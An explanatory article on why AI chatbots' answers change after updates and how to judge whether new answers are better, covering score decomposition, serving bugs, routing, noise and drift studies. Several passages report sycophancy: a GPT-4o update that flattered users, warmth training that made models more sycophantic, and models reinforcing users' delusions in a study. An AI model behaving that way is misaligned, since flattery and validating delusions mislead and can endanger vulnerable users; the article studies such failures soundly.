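# Why an AI system's answers change after a software update, and how to tell whether the new answers are better

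## What an update changes and what an evaluation measures

Developers of AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT keep changing them after release. They replace the underlying model, retrain it, or edit the instructions it runs on, so the same question can get a different answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and launch posts list at least seven such changes to ChatGPT's everyday model between January and August 2026. Developers usually present the new answers as better. Checking that claim requires finding out what changed in the system and whether the scoring method changed at the same time.

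### One question, two answers

One of those launch posts, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), shows an older and a newer model's replies to the same question side by side. A user in San Francisco asked whether they could cycle from the Mission district to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. The older model, GPT‑5.5 Instant, began with "Probably yes", followed by a bulleted forecast of rain, wind and temperature, a caveat about coastal mist, advice to bring a light windbreaker, and a warning about high surf and rip currents for anyone staying at the beach. The newer model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, replied that the rider should stay dry, said the headwind would matter more, suggested a light wind layer and offered to watch the forecast. When the user added a departure time of 5:30, the older model went through the forecast again, stretch by stretch, while the newer one wrote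 two short paragraphs.

OpenAI calls the second reply "the stronger answer" because it opens with what the user asked, identifies wind rather than rain as the real problem, and leaves out details a cyclist doesn't need. The first two reasons apply nearly as well to the older reply, which also opened with the answer and treated wind as more of a nuisance than rain. The clear difference is that the new reply is shorter. It omits the surf warning, which is useful only to someone who plans to swim. OpenAI designed the update to give more direct responses with less extra detail, so it largely judged the new answer by the update's own aims. Its verdict may still be right, but a reader who wanted a thorough answer could prefer the older reply.

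Some comparisons depend less on taste. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), a user shows the model some working for the equation √(x + 7) = x − 1 and asks whether it looks okay. GPT‑5.3 Instant and GPT‑5.5 Instant both approved the working at first, then found that the user's solution, x = 3, fails. The older model concluded that the equation has no real solution. The newer one found the error in the algebra and arrived at x = (3 + √33)/2, or about 4.37, which makes both sides of the equation about 3.37. Under any marking scheme based on the final result, the new answer is right and the old one is wrong, regardless of when the scheme was written.

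### The system and its names

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that determine how it continues the text it receives. Developers first set the weights through pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Further training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps of this later training. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training process rates them and adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely.

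The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the model's final behaviour. A developer can therefore change how a model answers a question about cycling without teaching it anything about bicycles or weather.

The developer can also change the answer without changing the weights, by editing the system prompt, which is text placed ahead of the conversation to tell the model how to behave. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. From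 here on, "update" means any change to the weights, the system prompt or anything else around a deployed system that can alter its answers, such as search tools, safety filters or the rules that determine which model receives a question.

Model names can make these changes harder to follow. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that does not change after release. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. When OpenAI put GPT‑5.5 Instant behind the alias chat-latest, software that requested chat-latest began receiving a different model with no change to its own code. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that all nine providers they examined offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently stands for. DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat in service since May 2024 while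 moving it through several models. Abraham and Bucknall call a change in behaviour a silent update when the provider gives no public notice that ties it to a named version and a date. Someone who tests a model through an alias in spring and again in autumn may have tested two different models.

### What counts as a measure

A measure turns responses into a score. It includes the questions, the marking, and the rule for adding up the marks.

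The simplest kind is an answer key, which would be enough to grade the algebra problem above. Even with a key, the score depends on how correct answers are counted. In one test of o3-pro, a model released in June 2025, OpenAI counted a question as solved only if the model got it right in all four attempts. A model that gets a question right three times out of four scores 75 per cent on it if each attempt counts separately, but zero under the stricter rule.

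Most everyday questions have no answer key, so evaluators use a rubric, which lists qualities and explains how to award points for each. The rubric can be applied by a person or by an automated judge, a language model that scores or compares another system's responses. With an automated judge, the scores depend partly on how its instructions are worded and on the judge model, which can itself change. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on telling a changed system from a changed judge, includes a prompt that has the judge give each response a whole number from 0 to 4 on each rubric. A second prompt keeps the same scale and judge model but instructs the judge to reserve 4 for flawless work and to choose the lower score when undecided between two. If a developer switched from the first prompt to the second between releases, its scores could fall even though its system had not changed.

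Developers also use human raters. OpenAI reported that expert reviewers preferred o3-pro to the related model o3 in every category it tested. Developers gather feedback from ordinary users too, often through an A/B test, in which they give some users the new version and others the old, then compare their reactions. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use.

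Two scores that seem to measure the same quality can count different things. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT‑5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims (false statements that the model presents as fact) than GPT‑5.3 Instant on medical, legal, financial and similar prompts. In August OpenAI reported that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with GPT‑5.6 Sol than with GPT‑5.5 Instant. The May figure counts claims and the August figure counts responses, so combining them would not give the total improvement since GPT‑5.3. Both counts also tend to fall when responses get shorter, because a shorter response contains fewer claims that could be false.

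Many measures are based on a written standard, a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI first published its standard, the Model Spec, in 2024. The Model Spec becomes a measure once somebody uses it to write test questions and marking instructions, as OpenAI did for the evaluation suite it released alongside *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

### Four scores instead of two

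Developers have good reasons to revise their measures, because tests become too easy and new products need new rules. But they may change the system at the same time. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a page that collects the company's notices, OpenAI did both on 29 October 2026. It made GPT‑6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for some users, and it published a revised Model Spec that changed some default behaviours and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style.

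Suppose a developer scores its old system at 70 out of 100, updates both the system and the measure, scores the new system at 76, and announces a gain of 6 points. Both scores are accurate, but they come from different measures. The comparison is missing the new responses' score on the old measure and the old responses' score on the new one. With invented numbers, the full table might look like this.

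| | Old responses | New responses | Effect of changing the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old measure | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| New measure | 75 | 76 | +1 |
| Effect of changing the measure | +5 | +8 | |

The announcement compares the top left score with the bottom right one. To work out how much of the 6-point difference comes from the system and how much from the measure, you need one of the other two scores, so there are two ways to do it.

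Change the responses first, with the old measure still in place, and the score drops from 70 to 68. Then bring in the new measure, and the score of those new responses rises from 68 to 76:

+6 = (68 − 70) + (76 − 68) = −2 + 8

Or change the measure first and re-score the old responses, which takes them from 70 to 75. Then replace the responses, and the score goes from 75 to 76:

+6 = (76 − 75) + (75 − 70) = +1 + 5

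Both sums add up exactly to the announced gain of 6 points. In the first, the update made the responses 2 points worse and the new measure added 8 points. In the second, the update made the responses 1 point better and the new measure added 5. Either way, most of the announced gain came from the new measure, but whether the update helped at all depends on which sum is used.

*What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) uses a similar table for systems that check claims against evidence, where a score can rise because the answers improve or because the evidence does. The gain again has two exact decompositions, which "allocate score changes, not causal effects on reasoning". The paper reports them in points rather than as percentages of the total gain, because percentages become unstable when the total is small. The invented example has this problem too, since the change of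 measure accounts for 133% of the gain on one route and 83% on the other. Averaging the two routes gives the update an effect of −0.5, which does not match its effect under either measure.

The two routes give different results because the new measure added 5 points to the old responses' scores and 8 to the new responses' scores. If it had added 5 to both, the new responses would have scored 73, and both routes would have given the update's effect as −2. The 3 extra points account for the whole difference between −2 and +1.

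Responses can gain extra points of this kind without any cheating. Suppose both measures score completeness and brevity, each out of 100. The old responses score 65 for completeness and 85 for brevity, and the new ones score 60 and 92. If the old measure gives completeness three quarters of the weight, the old responses score 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 85 = 70 overall and the new ones 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 92 = 68. If the new measure weights the two qualities equally, the overall scores are 75 and 76. All four numbers in the table follow from an update that traded some completeness for brevity and a revision of the measure that gave brevity more weight. The bike-ride replies differ in much the same way.

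*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) models an automated judge as a weighted combination of criteria plus an offset, which the judge converts into a score. If only the offset changes, scores rise or fall but the responses keep the same ranking, whereas a change in the weights can alter the ranking. In that case, no table can convert old scores to new ones, because two responses that used to tie may now score differently.

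Whether the invented update was an improvement therefore comes down to how much completeness should count, and the table cannot supply that. It would have settled more if both rows had pointed the same way, since the two measures would then have agreed at least on the direction. (Real scores also carry random variation, and a difference of 1 or 2 points may be nothing else.)

OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that compliance with its Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT‑4o to 87% for GPT‑5.4 Thinking on its new evaluation suite. It expected some of the increase simply because the Model Spec had changed since it trained the older models, though it also saw genuine improvement. In the companion post, OpenAI called the effect of measuring older models against newer policies small. A year earlier, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) made a similar point about an earlier comparison. It said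 that policy updates might explain some of the gain and that better alignment probably explained most of it, but did not say how much each contributed.

Scoring every model on the current standard is much better than subtracting scores from two different standards. In the invented example, the result would be +1 instead of the announced +6. This method would still miss the −2, because an older model can lose marks for breaking rules written after its developer trained it. Finding the −2 requires scoring the new responses on the old test with its old marking.

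A practical test of an update can also start with cross-scoring, or filling in all four cells, if the necessary materials are still available. If only the marking has changed, saved responses are enough. If the new measure includes new questions, somebody has to put them to the old system while it still runs. That period can be short. When GPT‑5.5 Instant replaced GPT‑5.3 Instant in May 2026, OpenAI kept the older model available to paying ChatGPT users for three months.

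## How an update changes an answer

An update can change a chatbot's answer by changing the model's weights, the system prompt, or the software that runs around the model. That software picks the model, adds background text, limits how long the model can reason, filters questions and replies, and turns the model's output into words.

### New training and its side effects

The same weights produce every reply, so training that makes one kind of response more likely can also change replies to questions the developer wasn't thinking about.

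The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT‑5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of "Nerdy", a personality users could select. One reward signal scored responses that mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures higher than comparable responses that didn't. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in others.

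The habit also spread to responses outside Nerdy. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's own responses as training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data for creature words. But GPT‑5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT‑5.4 despite never having a Nerdy setting. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding app, included an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This instruction could suppress GPT‑5.5's habit but not remove it from the model's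 weights.

An update meant to change a model's tone can have the side effect of making its answers less reliable. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were trained on responses rewritten in a warmer style. The rewriting instructions asked for reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the tone of a trusted friend, but required every factual detail to stay the same and additions to stay short. The trained models still became less reliable and more sycophantic. If the rewriting followed these instructions, it added no factual errors for the models to learn. They more likely learned to reassure people, and did so even when the accurate answer was unwelcome. Commercial developers combine many training aims and can counteract this effect, so the experiment shows a risk of training for warmth but not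 how large the effect is in any particular product.

In June 2025, OpenAI released a snapshot of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of responses. It withdrew the snapshot in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. OpenAI did not explain the connection between length and flagged content, but the update had clearly changed more than length.

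### Prompts, memory and filters

In May 2025 OpenAI edited GPT‑4o's system instructions so that the model would call the image generator when a user asked for a picture. On 22 January 2026 it edited GPT‑5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational.

Even one added instruction can unexpectedly make a model's answers worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes made in March and April 2026 to Claude Code, a programming tool built on the company's Claude models. One of them, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (requests to run commands or edit files) and to 100 words in its final response unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wanted to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy, although it also believed that the wordiness helped the model with hard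 problems.

Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating user complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the word limits on 20 April. The drop could be chance, since it was a single bad result among many evaluations and Anthropic gave no margin of error, but its appearance in both models makes that less likely.

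Retrieval, memory and tools change an answer by changing the information available to the model. Retrieval adds text from web pages or files, and memory adds notes from earlier conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI adjusted when GPT‑4o saves memories. In March 2026, it announced that GPT‑5.3 Instant would give richer, better-contextualized results when searching the web, but did not specify in the announcement whether the improvement came from new weights, new search software or both.

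Claude Code also gives the model a record of its earlier reasoning, including its reasons for particular edits. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less of the record, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

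A safety classifier, which is separate from the model, reads the question, the reply or both, and can block a response that the model would otherwise have given. Facchini (2026) reports in *Auditing a Moving Target* that Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Filters can also differ between sellers of the same model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI does not apply in its own API, the interface through which other software calls its models.

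### Which model answers, and how long it reasons

Some products choose the model separately for each message. When OpenAI launched GPT‑5 in August 2025, it made ChatGPT a single system that switches between models automatically. For a time, ChatGPT's router sent conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑5 Instant to handle these conversations and began sending them to that model instead if the user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. A distressed user could therefore get a reply from a different model without changing any setting.

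Usage limits can also change an answer without an update. Since March 2026, paying users who reach their limit for GPT‑5.4 Thinking have received answers from the smaller GPT‑5.4 mini.

The developer can also change how much a model reasons. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it replies, and more steps generally improve the answer but make the user wait longer. ChatGPT offered several levels of thinking time for GPT‑5.2 Thinking, and OpenAI changed three of them in less than four weeks.

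| Date in 2026 | Light | Standard | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Lowered | Lowered | Lowered by mistake |
| 3 February | No change announced | Lowered slightly again | No change announced |
| 4 February | No change announced | No change announced | Restored |

OpenAI lowered Light and Standard in January because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, and it cut Standard again after testing. It lowered Extended by accident, and for 25 days people who had chosen that setting to get more reasoning got less than it normally provided. OpenAI described all three changes in its release notes under 4 February, with no entry for 10 January, and did not give the size of the cuts or any effect on accuracy. Users may well have preferred the faster replies, but that does not show that the replies were as good.

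Anthropic made a similar trade in Claude Code on 4 March 2026, when it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. High effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort slightly reduced intelligence but greatly shortened waits on most tasks. The company explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, yet most stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, after customers said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

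Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. In this episode, the company deliberately accepted somewhat worse output in exchange for speed, which is consistent with that claim only if "model" excludes the settings it runs with.

### Faults in the serving software

A reply also depends on the computers and software that run the model. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software then picks one at random, usually from the most probable. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in these systems that made some Claude responses worse in August and September 2025.

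From 5 August, the first fault misdirected some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a new version that could read up to a million tokens at once. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the fault much more common, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the Claude Code users active during the fault had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some people got a run of poor replies while others noticed nothing.

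A second fault put the wrong characters into responses. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips, and the software occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. English replies could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. In *Claude degraded quality*, the programmer Willison used Anthropic's notice to calculate that Claude Opus 4.1 had problems for 56.5 hours. The fault continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

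The third involved numerical precision. Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, ran some operations in a more precise 32-bit format. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010. In the 16-bit format this rounds to about 0.4004. If one operation records the highest probability as 0.4010 and another keeps only tokens that reach it, the rounded value falls short and the software discards the very token it should have favoured. (The numbers are invented, but Anthropic did find that such mismatches could remove the most probable token.)

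Anthropic had worked around one case of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code, believed it had fixed the underlying cause and removed the workaround. That exposed a separate bug: a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

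Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and releases to small groups first. They missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a damaged token. The evaluations were also noisy, and at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8 per cent, the average score would have fallen by less than one point even if every misrouted request had failed completely. A test can detect a routing fault only if its questions are routed the same way as users' questions. Anthropic later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

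Anthropic also had no clear way to connect user complaints to particular changes. The faults had different symptoms and rates on different platforms, and the company's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

Anthropic did not catch the Claude Code bug of March 2026 in human or automated code review, several kinds of software test, or its own daily use. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, one of which hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version.

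### A new model, or the same model served differently

Each time DeepSeek pointed its alias deepseek-chat at a newer release, users got a different model under the same name. The faults of August 2025 came from changes in how Anthropic ran the models users requested, not from changes to the models themselves.

Facchini separates these cases by whether the name still refers to the same model. *Product drift* means that the provider has replaced or removed the model behind a name. *Version drift* means that the provider has kept the same model but changed how it is delivered, for example through infrastructure, filters or default settings. The cuts to GPT‑5.2's thinking time fit the definition of version drift. Product drift can occur even when the name includes a version number. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that requests for gemini-3.7-flash would now go to gemini-3.8-flash.

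If the provider keeps its promise, a dated snapshot protects against product drift but not against version drift. Anthropic promises that a fixed model name will keep the same model, but this promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model.

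Facchini found a possible example in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated OpenAI snapshot. Facchini asked the model to decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying the founder's name and university, and repeated the same 5,400 calls a year later with byte-identical prompts. The model gave founders from elite universities more money, by 0.47 standard deviations in September 2025 and 0.37 in September 2026. The overall pattern of nine such effects changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005), although no individual effect passed the study's strictest test.

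The outputs cannot show whether OpenAI served the snapshot differently or replaced it. The 2025 records also lack the model name that the server returned, so the study's code is the only evidence of which model it called. Facchini therefore treats version drift as an interpretation of the result.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) offers much weaker evidence. In its test, database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, and ordinary randomness could explain the failure.

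After product drift, the old model may still be available under another name, in which case a tester can put new questions to both models. After version drift, the tester usually can't request the old configuration and can compare the new answers only with responses that somebody saved.

### Why the new answer differs

Sometimes an answer changes because the facts have changed. If someone asks who runs a company before and after it appoints a new chief executive, two different answers can both be right. A system with web search may give the new name without any update, while a model without search needs new training or new text in its prompt. No entry in OpenAI's release notes from June 2025 to August 2026 gives changed facts as the reason for a change. The closest is the web-search improvement in GPT‑5.3 Instant, but that concerned how the system uses the information it finds.

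A developer can also revise an answer because its policy has changed. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, asking models to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. A reply that complied with the earlier text could fall short of the new one even if the facts had not changed. A new rule affects replies only once the developer builds it into the weights, the prompt or the filters. Behaviour can also change before the written rule does. More than three weeks before this revision, OpenAI had trained GPT‑5 Instant to respond better to people in distress.

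Other changes are accidents, such as the goblins and the Thai characters. Correcting an accident improves the system, but may only return it to how it was before. For example, OpenAI allowed more reasoning in GPT‑5.2's Extended setting on 5 February 2026 than on 3 February, but the same amount as on 9 January.

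## Telling a changed system from ordinary variation

A chatbot can give two different answers to the same question even if its developer changed nothing in between. So before looking for the cause of a new answer, it helps to know how much the old system's answers varied. Here, drift means a change in a system's behaviour over time that exceeds this ordinary variation. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, instead uses the word for differences between repeated runs of one unchanged model, which count as noise here.

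### Variation without an update

Most of the noise comes from sampling, the random choice of each token. The probabilities behind that choice come from scores that the model gives the tokens. If yᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. At 0.1, it picks the second about once in 22,000 draws. One different token can change the rest of the reply, because each later token depends on the text so far. At a temperature of 0.7, Nicholson got a new text from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on almost every run.

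At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt should then give the same text every time, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the outputs of commercial APIs still vary at this setting.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If you round to three significant figures after each step, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that chatbot servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The calculation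 can be repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which other requests share it. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these tiny differences matter when the two highest-scoring tokens have nearly equal scores, because rounding can then change which one ranks first.

Engineers can remove this effect by making the order of the sums independent of the batch, but this slows the system, and few providers would accept the slowdown for ordinary chat. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent for its version, compared with 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier one.

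Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by as much as 15 per cent between its best and worst runs. When they ran one of the smaller models on their own computers without the usual speed optimisations, the variation disappeared, which suggests that it came from how the providers ran the models.

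The variation also depended on the questions and on whether the chosen options or the exact wording were compared. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT‑4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6 per cent of the questions, but worded its response identically for only 36.8 per cent. On college mathematics, it chose the same option every time for just half of the 100 questions. Longer responses tended to be less stable. These percentages are for models from 2024 and won't carry over to current ones, but with differences this large, a single noise figure for a model is not much use. The noise has to be measured on the same questions, and with the same scoring, as the comparison it is meant to support.

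### The null test and paired comparison

A null test measures ordinary variation by comparing two samples from the same unchanged system, so any difference between them is noise. If two runs of the old version disagree on 6 per cent of answers and the old and new versions disagree on 7 per cent, there is little sign that the update changed how the system answers.

Two runs of the same version made a minute apart can understate the noise because they may reach the same servers under the same load. A null test spread over several days includes more of the conditions that an ordinary before-and-after comparison would meet. The test has to happen while the old version is still available, because one saved set of responses cannot show how much a second set would have differed.

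Testers can reduce the noise with a paired comparison, in which they ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers question by question. If one version gets easier questions than the other, the difference in difficulty will look like a difference between versions. Using the same questions largely removes this effect, leaving only the variation in the answers themselves and any real change.

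### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on mathematics, sensitive questions, an opinion survey, questions that required several searches, programming, a medical exam and visual puzzles. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1 to keep randomness low. Because OpenAI offered the two versions as separate snapshots, they already knew that the system had changed and were testing how its answers had changed.

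"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?", a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues, includes an early null test, which runs the same version twice and compares the answers. On an opinion survey of 1,506 multiple-choice questions, GPT‑3.5 answered 27 per cent of the questions differently in June than in March. Between two runs of the same version, answers differed on 2.8 per cent of the questions for March and 7.0 per cent for June, so random variation explains only a small part of the 27 per cent. The noise could have been larger for GPT‑4 or for tasks that need long answers.

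Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that, in the first version of the study, GPT‑4 correctly identified 97.6 per cent of 500 primes in March and only 2.4 per cent in June. The result made the news, and many users who already suspected that GPT‑4 had got worse took it as proof.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the study had found changed behaviour and that readers had mistaken it for lost capability. They distinguished what a model can do, its capability, from what it does in response to a particular prompt, its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat for routine updates. The cheaper training that follows can change behaviour a great deal while leaving the capabilities mostly as they were.

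Narayanan and Kapoor doubted the prime-number result because all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100 per cent without doing any arithmetic. When they tested both versions on 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime), the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On this evidence, neither version could recognise primes, and the update had only switched the default guess.

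Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT‑4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 per cent to 51.1 per cent. The June figure fits the objection well, because that version labelled about 99 per cent of the numbers composite, and giving the same answer every time scores 50 per cent on a balanced set.

The choice of composites also matters for the March figure of 84.0 per cent, which looks more like real skill. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only composites with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognise. The revised study drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. Someone who called these numbers composite and everything else prime would get every prime and two thirds of the composites right, and score just under 84 per cent. That does not prove that GPT‑4 used this shortcut, but its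 score gives no reason to think it could do more.

The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version wrote out some working, averaging 638 characters per response, whereas the June version averaged 4 and usually just answered "No". The March version scored 84.0 per cent with this prompt and 59.6 per cent without the request for steps, so the missing steps may explain about three quarters of the June version's fall to 51.1. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March responses and judged the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor read similar responses and noticed that the model listed the possible factors without dividing by any of them. They admitted that the line between carrying out a method and pretending to is unclear.

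The objection still largely holds for primes after the revision. The June version stopped following an instruction, and its answers on this prompt became worthless, but neither study shows that it lost an ability it had in March. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence of degraded capability and said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out.

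The programming result supports Narayanan and Kapoor more clearly. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that tests submitted programs, and submitted each response exactly as the model wrote it. GPT‑4's pass rate fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June. The prompt had asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks around the code, and the site could not run it with the marks included. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the study had not checked whether the code itself was correct. Chen and colleagues did so in the revised paper. With the extra text removed, the March pass rate stayed at 52 per cent and the June rate rose to 70 per cent.

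The June version probably wrote better code than the March version, although with 50 problems the gain from 26 to 35 correct programs could be partly luck. But for anyone whose software ran the responses directly, the number of working programs fell from 26 to 5. A developer and a customer could reasonably disagree about which result matters.

Formatting can also create an apparent gain. On the questions that required several searches, GPT‑4's score rose from 1.2 per cent to 37.8 per cent between March and June. At least part of the rise came from the surrounding software, which expected responses in a particular format and returned an error when the March version didn't use it. In one example, the March version found the right answer but got no credit.

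### One GPT-5 name, two months apart

A more recent case is harder to interpret because the model name tested was an alias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations. Graders marked each response for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

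In early October 2025, researchers tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest on 14 opening prompts. They compared the results with those of SpiralBench, an existing benchmark that had tested the same alias on the same prompts in mid-August. GPT‑5 graded both sets. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one in August, but helpful behaviour outweighed harmful in October. Human graders also scored the October conversations, averaging 5.05 per turn for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful.

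An update is a likely explanation for the reversal. OpenAI's documentation says that gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, and on 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. If the October tests came after that date, the reversal may be the improvement OpenAI announced. Kirgis and colleagues describe the version as unchanged between the two tests, but the model behind an alias can change while the alias stays the same.

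Something other than a change in the system could explain the reversal, because different teams ran the two sets of conversations. SpiralBench ran the August tests itself, and a small difference in settings or in the instructions to the simulated user could have had a large effect over 20 turns, since each reply shapes the next message. The service that carried the October requests could also have handled them differently. Nobody ran a null test, so we don't know how much two runs in the same week would have differed. Chance in the choice of 14 conversations is a weaker explanation, because the reversal was much larger than the standard errors of the October scores, which were below 1.

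GPT‑4o is a partial control. Its results stayed roughly level between August and October, which makes a general change in the judge or the procedure less likely. But GPT‑4o already showed so much more harmful behaviour than helpful behaviour (12.70 against 0.29 per turn) that a friendlier or tougher simulated user might have made little difference. GPT‑5's behaviour was more evenly balanced, so the same change in the user could have affected it more. A second run through each team's setup in the same week would have separated the two explanations.

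The study also shows why tests before and after an update need to use the same interface. In October, GPT‑4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the API. Someone who tested the API before an update and the website after it could have mistaken this difference for a large improvement caused by the update.

### How small a change a test can detect

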